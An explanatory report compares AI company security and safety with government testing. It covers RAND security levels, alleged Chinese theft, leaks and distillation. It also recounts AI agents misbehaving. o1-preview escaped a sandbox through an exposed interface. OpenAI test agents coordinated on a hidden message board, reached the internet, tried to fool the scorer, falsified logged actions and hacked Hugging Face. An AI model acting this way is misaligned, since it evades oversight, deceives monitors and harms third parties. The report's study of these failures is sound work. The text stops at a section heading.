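# Security and safety practices at frontier AI companies compared with government-run testing

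## What is being compared, and who says the companies fall short?

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They mostly decide for themselves how to protect those models, how to test them and when to sell them. Governments have built their own testing programmes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Critics of the companies argue that a foreign state could easily steal from them and that their safety work does little to restrain them. Some want governments to take over part of this work.

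Security, in this debate, means protecting models, methods and computer systems against theft, sabotage and intrusion. Safety means keeping a model from causing serious harm, whether a user misuses it or the model behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A company can be good at one and bad at the other, but safety depends partly on security, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the protections its maker put around it.

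A thief would steal a model by copying the file that holds its weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished file is the model, so anyone who has it can skip the cost of training. Companies also hold algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods that make training work or make it cheaper. These are harder to protect because an engineer can remember them after leaving the building.

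An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the model's actions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a case in which the confinement failed. OpenAI had asked its model o1-preview to recover a line of text from a software container, but a bug kept the container from starting. Without being told to, the model scanned the network to find out why, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new container that printed the text.

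Companies also put safeguards on the models they sell. They train the models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use. Testers often turn some of these safeguards off to see what the model can do without them, so an alarming test result does not always apply to the product customers use.

### The claim about theft

The critics' first claim is that company security would not stop a state whose intelligence services had made theft a priority. Several critics also assert that China has already committed such a theft, which needs different evidence from a claim about what a state could do.

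Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that model weights would need protection against states within a few years and that algorithmic insights needed it immediately. He estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power required for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year, or about ten over two years and a hundred over four. A country that stole the methods would therefore gain as much as it would from building a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

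By contrast, he described AI companies where thousands of people could reach the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal separation. He thought the companies could fix some of this on their own, and could resist ordinary commercial espionage by copying quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an insider could give away in an hour's conversation. On defending against a state's full effort, he relied on an unnamed security expert, who judged that China could probably steal the model weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something close to a government project would cut the chance of theft below 10%. He said companies hold back because a measure that slows research by 10% hurts a company that adopts it alone, even if the country would gain from every company adopting it.

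Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence can be checked. Google DeepMind's safety framework defines security levels from 0 to 4, and by his reading the company placed itself at 0. Based on a scale for protecting model weights from RAND, an American research institute, he said a company would need level 3 to defend against North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He also cited the US indictment of a Google engineer named Ding. Prosecutors said Ding pasted source files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a private account.

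OpenAI was also breached. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a staff forum, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of New York Times reporting that drew on two unnamed sources. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. As far as they knew, the intruder was a private person and no foreign state was involved, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. Aschenbrenner later wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep China and others from stealing its secrets. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, disputed his account of the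 company's security but confirmed the breach. CryptoSlate quotes her as saying that OpenAI had dealt with it and informed the board before he joined.

The more serious accusations come from Gladstone AI, a consultancy run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. For their first report, commissioned by the US State Department, they spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. For their 2025 report, they interviewed over 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. Citing company insiders, they write that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They also write that all the American frontier companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The second claim relies on an unnamed former defence official with counterintelligence experience.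 They advise readers to assume that the Chinese government has all of the companies' algorithmic secrets, but acknowledge that they have no specific information on which Chinese firms received them.

Their most concrete allegation comes from one former OpenAI researcher, also unnamed. He described a flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said that colleagues had reported both flaws and that both went unfixed for months. He did not know whether anyone had since fixed them. OpenAI told TIME that the claims were unclear and "appear outdated", and that a committee of its board oversees a rigorous security programme (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). In that reply, OpenAI did not deny that the flaws had existed.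 But the allegation rests on a single witness, and the brothers blacked out some of the technical detail that an outsider would need to judge his account.

Gladstone points to public cases, including phishing attempts against OpenAI staff, the Google engineer, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to customers' data. None of these involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The brothers also told Perrigo that intruders had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a large American company's AI data centre, but did not name the company or say what was taken.

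It is hard to tell from Chinese AI models whether a company's technology has been stolen. The Washington Times (2024) reported the Harris brothers' account of a company security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. The brothers remarked that a competent thief would be unlikely to reveal the theft. A strong Chinese model does not prove theft either. The Harrises themselves credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with three techniques that together raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold, and DeepSeek published them.

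The claim that a determined state could get in is much better supported than the claim that one already has the weights. Named outside specialists support the first claim. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued to Perrigo that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's services are far more capable than criminal gangs. The policy institute IAPS likewise judged, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced states.

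Much of the later writing mostly repeats earlier claims and adds little evidence. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called for government-audited data centres and security clearances for staff. He relied on Gladstone's report and compared the companies' security to Swiss cheese. The comparison came from the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner had quoted a year earlier. Andreessen believed that China had completely penetrated the companies, but he had presented this as his own assumption.

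OpenAI and Google DeepMind have responded by defending their security. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the New York Times in 2024 that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it takes security seriously. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, instead said in The Star that theft of the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. Aschenbrenner partly agreed, as he also thought that losing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would matter little. That argument depended on the models of 2024 being weak, so it stops holding as models improve.

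### The claim about appearances

The second claim is that safety work changes how the companies look more than what they do. Published policies and test reports cannot refute it, because a company concerned with appearances would produce them too. Evidence against it would be a case where a safety finding delayed, limited or cancelled something the company wanted to do.

The critics here rely almost entirely on unnamed people. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) draws on Gladstone's first report, in which one employee described a "lax approach to safety" that came from the wish not to slow down. Another doubted that their employer could contain a highly capable model, even though the company expected to build one soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices judged that it was gaming its evaluations. A developer that knows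 the questions in advance can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it passes. Teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour, so an outsider may learn nothing from a pass.

Harris and Harris write that current techniques for controlling models serve mostly for "brand protection", such as keeping a model from saying anything controversial, but they offer no measurement for this. Many of the insiders they interviewed expected that if a model showed signs of deceiving people, managers would apply only a superficial fix and release it. These employees see their companies' decisions up close, so their prediction deserves some weight, but they were not describing a decision anyone had made.

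Aschenbrenner's first-hand testimony describes a similar pattern in security. In a podcast quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI data breach*, he said OpenAI's managers told him security was their top priority but would not spend money or accept trade-offs for basic measures. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, instead uses a rough estimate of staffing, by which the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight and safety roles are tiny beside the spending on capability. This evidence has the merit of being quantitative, but it measures effort, and a small team with the authority to block a release would restrain a company more than a large team without it.

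### Who is speaking

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. He called the dismissal politically motivated. Bourgeois said Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to it, and Fortune (2024) relayed a report that the company accused him of leaking information to journalists. He has since built a hedge fund on the ideas in his essays. The fund holds an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which summarises a Financial Times report of November 2026. He backed Anthropic in a letter to his investors the same month, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) was written on the eve of his wedding to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's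 chief executive.

None of this explains the 2024 chapter, which accused the leading American companies as a group. But it is a reason to be careful with any statement he makes today that ranks Anthropic above its rivals.

Gladstone has a commercial reason to find large threats. It advises US federal agencies on AI, and its 2025 report recommends a larger role for government and offers private briefings on matters omitted from the public version. The State Department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's assessment was one source among many and did not explicitly represent the government's views. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many of the insiders feared losing their influence over decisions if they spoke publicly. That is a plausible reason not to, but their silence leaves readers unable to tell well-placed witnesses from disgruntled ones.

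### Three kinds of government-run testing

People who want governments to do this work better often speak of "government testing" as one thing. It takes at least three forms.

- **Classified assessment.** Staff of the security agencies test a model on classified systems, where they can compare its abilities with secret knowledge of real weapons, real networks and real adversaries. US Executive Order 14409 applies the label "covered frontier model" to a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that is itself classified. Outsiders see little of the method or the result.
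- **A public institute.** UK AISI tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies. Where access depends on agreement, the company has a say in what the testers see and when.
- **A national laboratory that holds the model.** The laboratory runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, under its own guards. The government then has to protect the file, as the company does.

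Comparing any of these with a company is uneven. A company trains its models, stores them for years and serves them to millions of customers from many data centres. Situational Awareness argues that the machines serving a model are likely to outnumber those that trained it, and that a spy could take the weights from either. A tester commonly has access to one model for days or weeks. If that access runs through the company's own servers, the tester never holds the weights and cannot lose them, so a record free of thefts is not evidence that it can guard them well. The national laboratory is the fairest comparison, though it has far fewer users and points of entry to guard. Governments also lose secrets. Aschenbrenner, who wants their help, includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government among his examples of what spies can do.

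### Theft, containment and the power to act

Three yardsticks make the comparison manageable.

*Theft* concerns whether an attacker can take the weights or the algorithmic insights, which depends on who the attacker is. Protection that stops a criminal gang may fail against an intelligence service, so calling a company "secure" means little without naming the attacker. Insights need separate treatment because a company with perfectly secure servers could still lose a method to a rival who hires the engineer.

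*Containment* concerns whether a model stays inside its test. The o1-preview case shows how this differs from theft, since no outsider attacked anything and the weakness was a setting the testers had left open. A government facility can make the same mistake, but the mistake should do less harm on a network with no outside connection.

*Power to act* means whether a bad result can stop a release, and who decides. Inside a company, the people who receive the result usually also want to sell the model. A public institute has no commercial stake in the model, but it may also have no authority over its release. A security agency may have to keep its findings secret from the customers they concern. Publishing a result can put pressure on a company through its buyers, its staff or a legislature, but the company remains free to release the model.

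## How well are the companies protected against theft?

Each of RAND's security levels matches a set of protections to the attackers it should stop, so readers can place a company on the scale without relying on words like "secure". *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which set out the levels, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It covers only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, extended the scale to unpublished methods.

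### How the scale works

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and gave each class a matching security level (SL), from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should be able to stop attackers in the third class and any weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
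| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with fewer resources but existing access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion |

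RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, whereas the fifth class covers only the few operations they consider most important. A company that can stop criminals but not states is therefore exposed to routine espionage as well as to a rare all-out effort.

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others work through people (bribery, extortion, or placing a spy among job applicants), through suppliers, or through physical access, including armed break-ins. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the target model's answers without accessing the weights file.

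The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protections. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states. A company that worries only about criminals has no reason to defend against those eight, and may not have thought of them. RAND used the scores to build the security levels, putting each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it guards against. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

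At SL1 a company takes the precautions of any careful office. It encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second login factor and installs updates within a few weeks. At SL2 it applies ordinary precautions everywhere. It keeps weights only on servers, gives staff physical security keys, hires an accredited outside firm to test its defences and has someone on call at all hours. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

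Under SL3, companies assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. Even authorised researchers can no longer open the weights file and must use tools that make copying difficult. One of RAND's designs lets a researcher run any code on the weights but take out only 1 GB of results a month. Some frontier models already fill 1 TB or more, so copying one at that rate would take over 80 years. But a thief could make do with a compressed or partial copy, and RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which would cut the time to about eight years. The time depends just as much on how many people have access. An intruder who controlled 50 such accounts, the cap RAND gives as an example, would need only about two months.

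At SL4, the company no longer relies on software for its most important protections. Limited-capacity cables restrict how much data can leave the protected machines. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by having the chip decrypt them only inside a sealed area that runs approved code. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of state-level attacks, and it can veto product decisions.

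SL5 adds near-total isolation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve that level, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and each layer should hold even if all the others have failed.

The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to bring the number of people with access down to the low tens. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

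### What separates SL3 from SL5

A workplace at SL3 still resembles a technology company with strict rules, while one at SL5 is closer to an intelligence agency. The SL5 column below includes what carries over from SL4.

| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights | At most 100 people through output-limited tools, 50 in an isolated room, and 20 with the power to make copies | Nobody alone; devices that run the model for users cannot output the weights at all |
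| Networks | A cloud network reserved for sensitive data, with outside connections | Complete isolation for stored weights; at most 50 GB a month may leave, in any form |
| Hardware | Machines reserved for the weights, from reputable suppliers | Mathematical proof that key components work correctly; no cameras, antennas or working USB ports; frequent inspections for tampering |
| Staff vetting | Background checks for everyone; new screening every six months for those with access | Vetting modelled on the US programme for people who handle nuclear weapons |
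| Buildings | At least two locked doors or checkpoints; frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Several armed guards at all times; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND left much of SL5's engineering open. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to fill it in with a draft covering the requirements that a company would have to plan years ahead. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for the whole research network to have no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that load the weights, and those machines run only code that staff have tested and signed. There is a physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave, so an intruder who defeated every other protection would still need too long to send out a copy of the weights. Larger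 transfers must go on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

The buildings follow the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified work, which include shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop a second person from slipping in behind the first. Staff fall into five tiers of sensitivity. Only the top tier may enter the protected zones without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

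Parts of this design do not yet exist. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protections for memory and code depend on the server's main processor, while under the draft, the AI chip would enforce them itself. Chip makers also do not design against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether any amount of encryption can protect a long-distance link from a state.

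Another problem is that the draft covers developing, training and internally using a model, but not selling access to the public. For public use, RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that would run a model without ever releasing its weights, but in 2024 it knew of no working version. A company could therefore come much closer to SL5 with a model it uses only internally than with one it serves to millions of customers.

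### Why algorithmic insights are harder to guard

The weights are one very large file, and a company can decide where to keep it, but an insight can be in source code, a design document, a slide and several people's heads at once. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. Participants at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data slow down the theft of weights but don't prevent such short ideas from leaking.

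The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights give the thief a ready-to-run model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. Aschenbrenner used the same rate to argue that the methods needed protecting first.

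Their list has 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the weights report. Six are new:

- former employees;
- conversations in which someone coaxes out a secret;
- a glance over a colleague's shoulder;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoned training data that makes a model gather secrets and release them later.

The experts worried most about spying through people. They also rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

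The parallel scale of insight security levels runs from ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds others, mainly compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only those who need to know. ISL3 makes it formal, with access lists for each compartment, and adds a ban on personal devices for AI research and software that flags unusual behaviour by staff. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee could get into only one of them. The company also restricts international travel and forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At ISL5 nobody works in more than one of the top compartments or handles the protected insights from home, and researchers may have to live on site.

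These rules interfere with the work they protect, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts accepted that strong measures would help and would be costly, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost.

A company can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. They think most frontier companies may already have the measures in the lower levels for insights, but they don't present this as a finding.

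### Where the companies stand

No official body certifies a company at a RAND level, so the public has only estimates and the companies' own accounts. The most specific estimate comes from *Security*, a talk that Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave on 30 May 2025. She judged that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that the estimate was her own and that none of this was public. She works with the companies' security staff, so she is well placed to judge, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security.

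The estimate may have been generous. Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 prohibits this, so any company where it happened had not fully met SL2.

The evidence that no company has reached SL5 is more consistent. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the group, states that current best practices fall short of SL5. It adds that, on the present path, companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The March 2026 draft treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, so security leaders at both companies have helped to describe the level.

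Companies also aim for different levels of security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. A company that uses RAND's levels may also define them more loosely than RAND does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures listed under them.

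Newer information comes mainly from Anthropic. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale its access controls had not been built for. The company put other work aside where necessary and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

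Anthropic says it cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating, and retired old shared systems. It also extended monitoring on individual machines so that staff would notice unexpected behaviour as it happened. By early summer, most of the reassigned teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

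These changes improve security on the paths a thief would use. Having fewer standing accounts brings Anthropic closer to RAND's SL3 rule that nobody should have permanent access. Blocking outbound traffic by default removes many ways to send out a large file, but approved connections stay open, and SL4 would put a hardware limit on those as well. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts before or after the change, or claim a RAND level, so outsiders can tell that its security improved but not by how much.

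Part of the reason for the work was that an AI model might steal the weights itself. Anthropic now includes its own models escaping its systems among the risks its security has to handle, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking a misbehaving model. The SL5 draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but has no measures specific to it yet.

The public evidence is consistent with the better-protected companies being at around SL3. Thiergart's estimate is a year and a half old, and at least one company has done substantial work since. But SL4 would require hardware limits and specialised equipment that no company's account here describes, and it is meant to stop the kind of attack that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year.

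### Known leaks and intrusions

According to RAND, the weights of a model that was among the best at the time have leaked irreversibly at least once, and perhaps twice. RAND cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as theft, but the owner loses control of the model either way.

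The other confirmed cases involved information or access. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's messaging system and obtained staff discussions but not models, which on RAND's scales was a failure to protect insights. The breach also shows that protecting the weights is not enough, because engineers had put valuable information in their messages.

The case of the Google engineer Linwei Ding supports the same conclusion. Prosecutors say he got files out through a note-taking application, and Thiergart put the loss at more than 500 documents related to chip design. ISL3 includes copy-and-paste controls and software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company. Google either lacked such controls on his laptop or had ones that a simple workaround defeated. Yet Thiergart described Google as the company most people consider a leader in security.

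SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders from a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day the model was announced. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

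One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where to find the model by using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that provides AI training services. Two weeks after the announcement, the group reportedly still had access, though it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's core systems.

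The group used the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off the access, which would be impossible with a stolen copy. How the group got in still matters, because both weak points were at outside firms, and RAND's SL3 requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. Anthropic had begun its hardening campaign that same month, but stronger defences around its own clusters would not have fixed a weakness at a contractor.

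In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six China-based AI companies had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In 2024 RAND's experts were unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. The agencies' statement removes much of that doubt for distillation, at least about whether companies attempt it at scale.

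Guarding the weights file does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. RAND's SL3 calls for limits on how much one account can ask, and for software that detects distillation even when the copier spreads it over many accounts. Both measures have to work without driving away paying customers who also send many questions.

The security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that could make distillation cheaper. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported in October that the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the working a model produces on the way to an answer, from one model to another. Such traces could teach a rival model more than finished answers do. The report describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, not a known attack.

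### What the lack of a known theft is worth

The access to Mythos, the distillation campaigns and the OpenAI flaw all became public after the *International AI Safety Report 2026* made its count, and none of them involved a stolen weights file. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have come to light since, but that does not show that the companies' defences are holding.

How well justified that conclusion is depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five thefts by a leading state comes to light within a few years. Someone who initially put the chance of a theft at 50% should then lower it only to about 44% after hearing of none. If nine in ten thefts came to light, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

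The higher figure is more plausible for thefts by amateurs and criminals. People who steal for attention, money or ideology tend to publish what they took, sell it or make threats, and the Meta case became known because someone put the model online. The lack of public reports of such thefts is therefore fair evidence that these attackers have rarely succeeded against the leading companies, which fits the estimates that put those companies near SL3.

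Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that AI companies also lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A company may therefore have no way of learning that a foreign intelligence service has its weights.

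A company that discovers a security breach may not disclose it. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from a newspaper a year later, and journalists reported the access to Mythos before Anthropic commented. Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its models had reached outside computer systems during tests. But a company that discovered a theft of weights would have stronger reasons to stay quiet, such as concern about the reaction of customers and investors, or a continuing investigation.

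None of this makes a theft likely. A state that could steal the weights may prefer to steal the methods, or be content with distillation, which is less risky. But the silence does little to settle the question for the attackers who matter most at SL4 and SL5.

Theft of algorithmic insights is even harder to establish. Copying an idea doesn't remove the original and may leave no trace on any server. A rival that later uses the same technique may have stolen it, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out independently.

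## What went wrong in the companies' own tests in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic reported that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack and had switched off some safeguards for the tests. That left the test environment as the main barrier between a model and the internet.

### OpenAI restarted a test that had already gone wrong

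In OpenAI's case, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, although the agents should have been working separately. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission.

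A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

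By 4 July the agents had overloaded the software store and made it unavailable. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the store. It rebuilt the store and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet in the early hours of 8 July and had a new message board running that afternoon.

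The leaders of the 5 July response did not know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They repaired a compromised piece of software, which was a reasonable response to that problem but did not address the agents' cooperation to get around their restrictions. Other staff had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June, so the company had the information it needed, but that information did not reach the response leaders before testing restarted.

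The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it did not know which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

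OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened.

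OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

### What the August reports concluded

OpenAI blamed both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The models had learned in training to cheat on difficult tasks, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI already had software that scanned many models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

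That estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, correctly identified the test that triggered it and let the test continue.

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Its blog post says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". The company was still reviewing why the warnings had not led to action.

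OpenAI's choice of test made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI still gave the tasks to unusually persistent agents, with enough computing time for some to keep trying for days.

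OpenAI also invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in its first announcement that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions.

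The two August accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agent records they examined contained falsified actions, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. These falsifications were small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt of this kind affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two accounts may describe different logs, but the discrepancy matters because monitoring depends on accurate records.

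The outside review was independent in some respects. The investigators took no payment, read more than a thousand unredacted records and could describe the terms of their work. But OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They had six days on site and could not question the main research model. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

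More importantly, the agreement excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes from the review. The review therefore gives strong evidence of what the agents did but almost none of why the company failed to stop them. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, but the public account of the organisational failure comes from the company itself. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought that account still left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

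### Anthropic found an open connection months later

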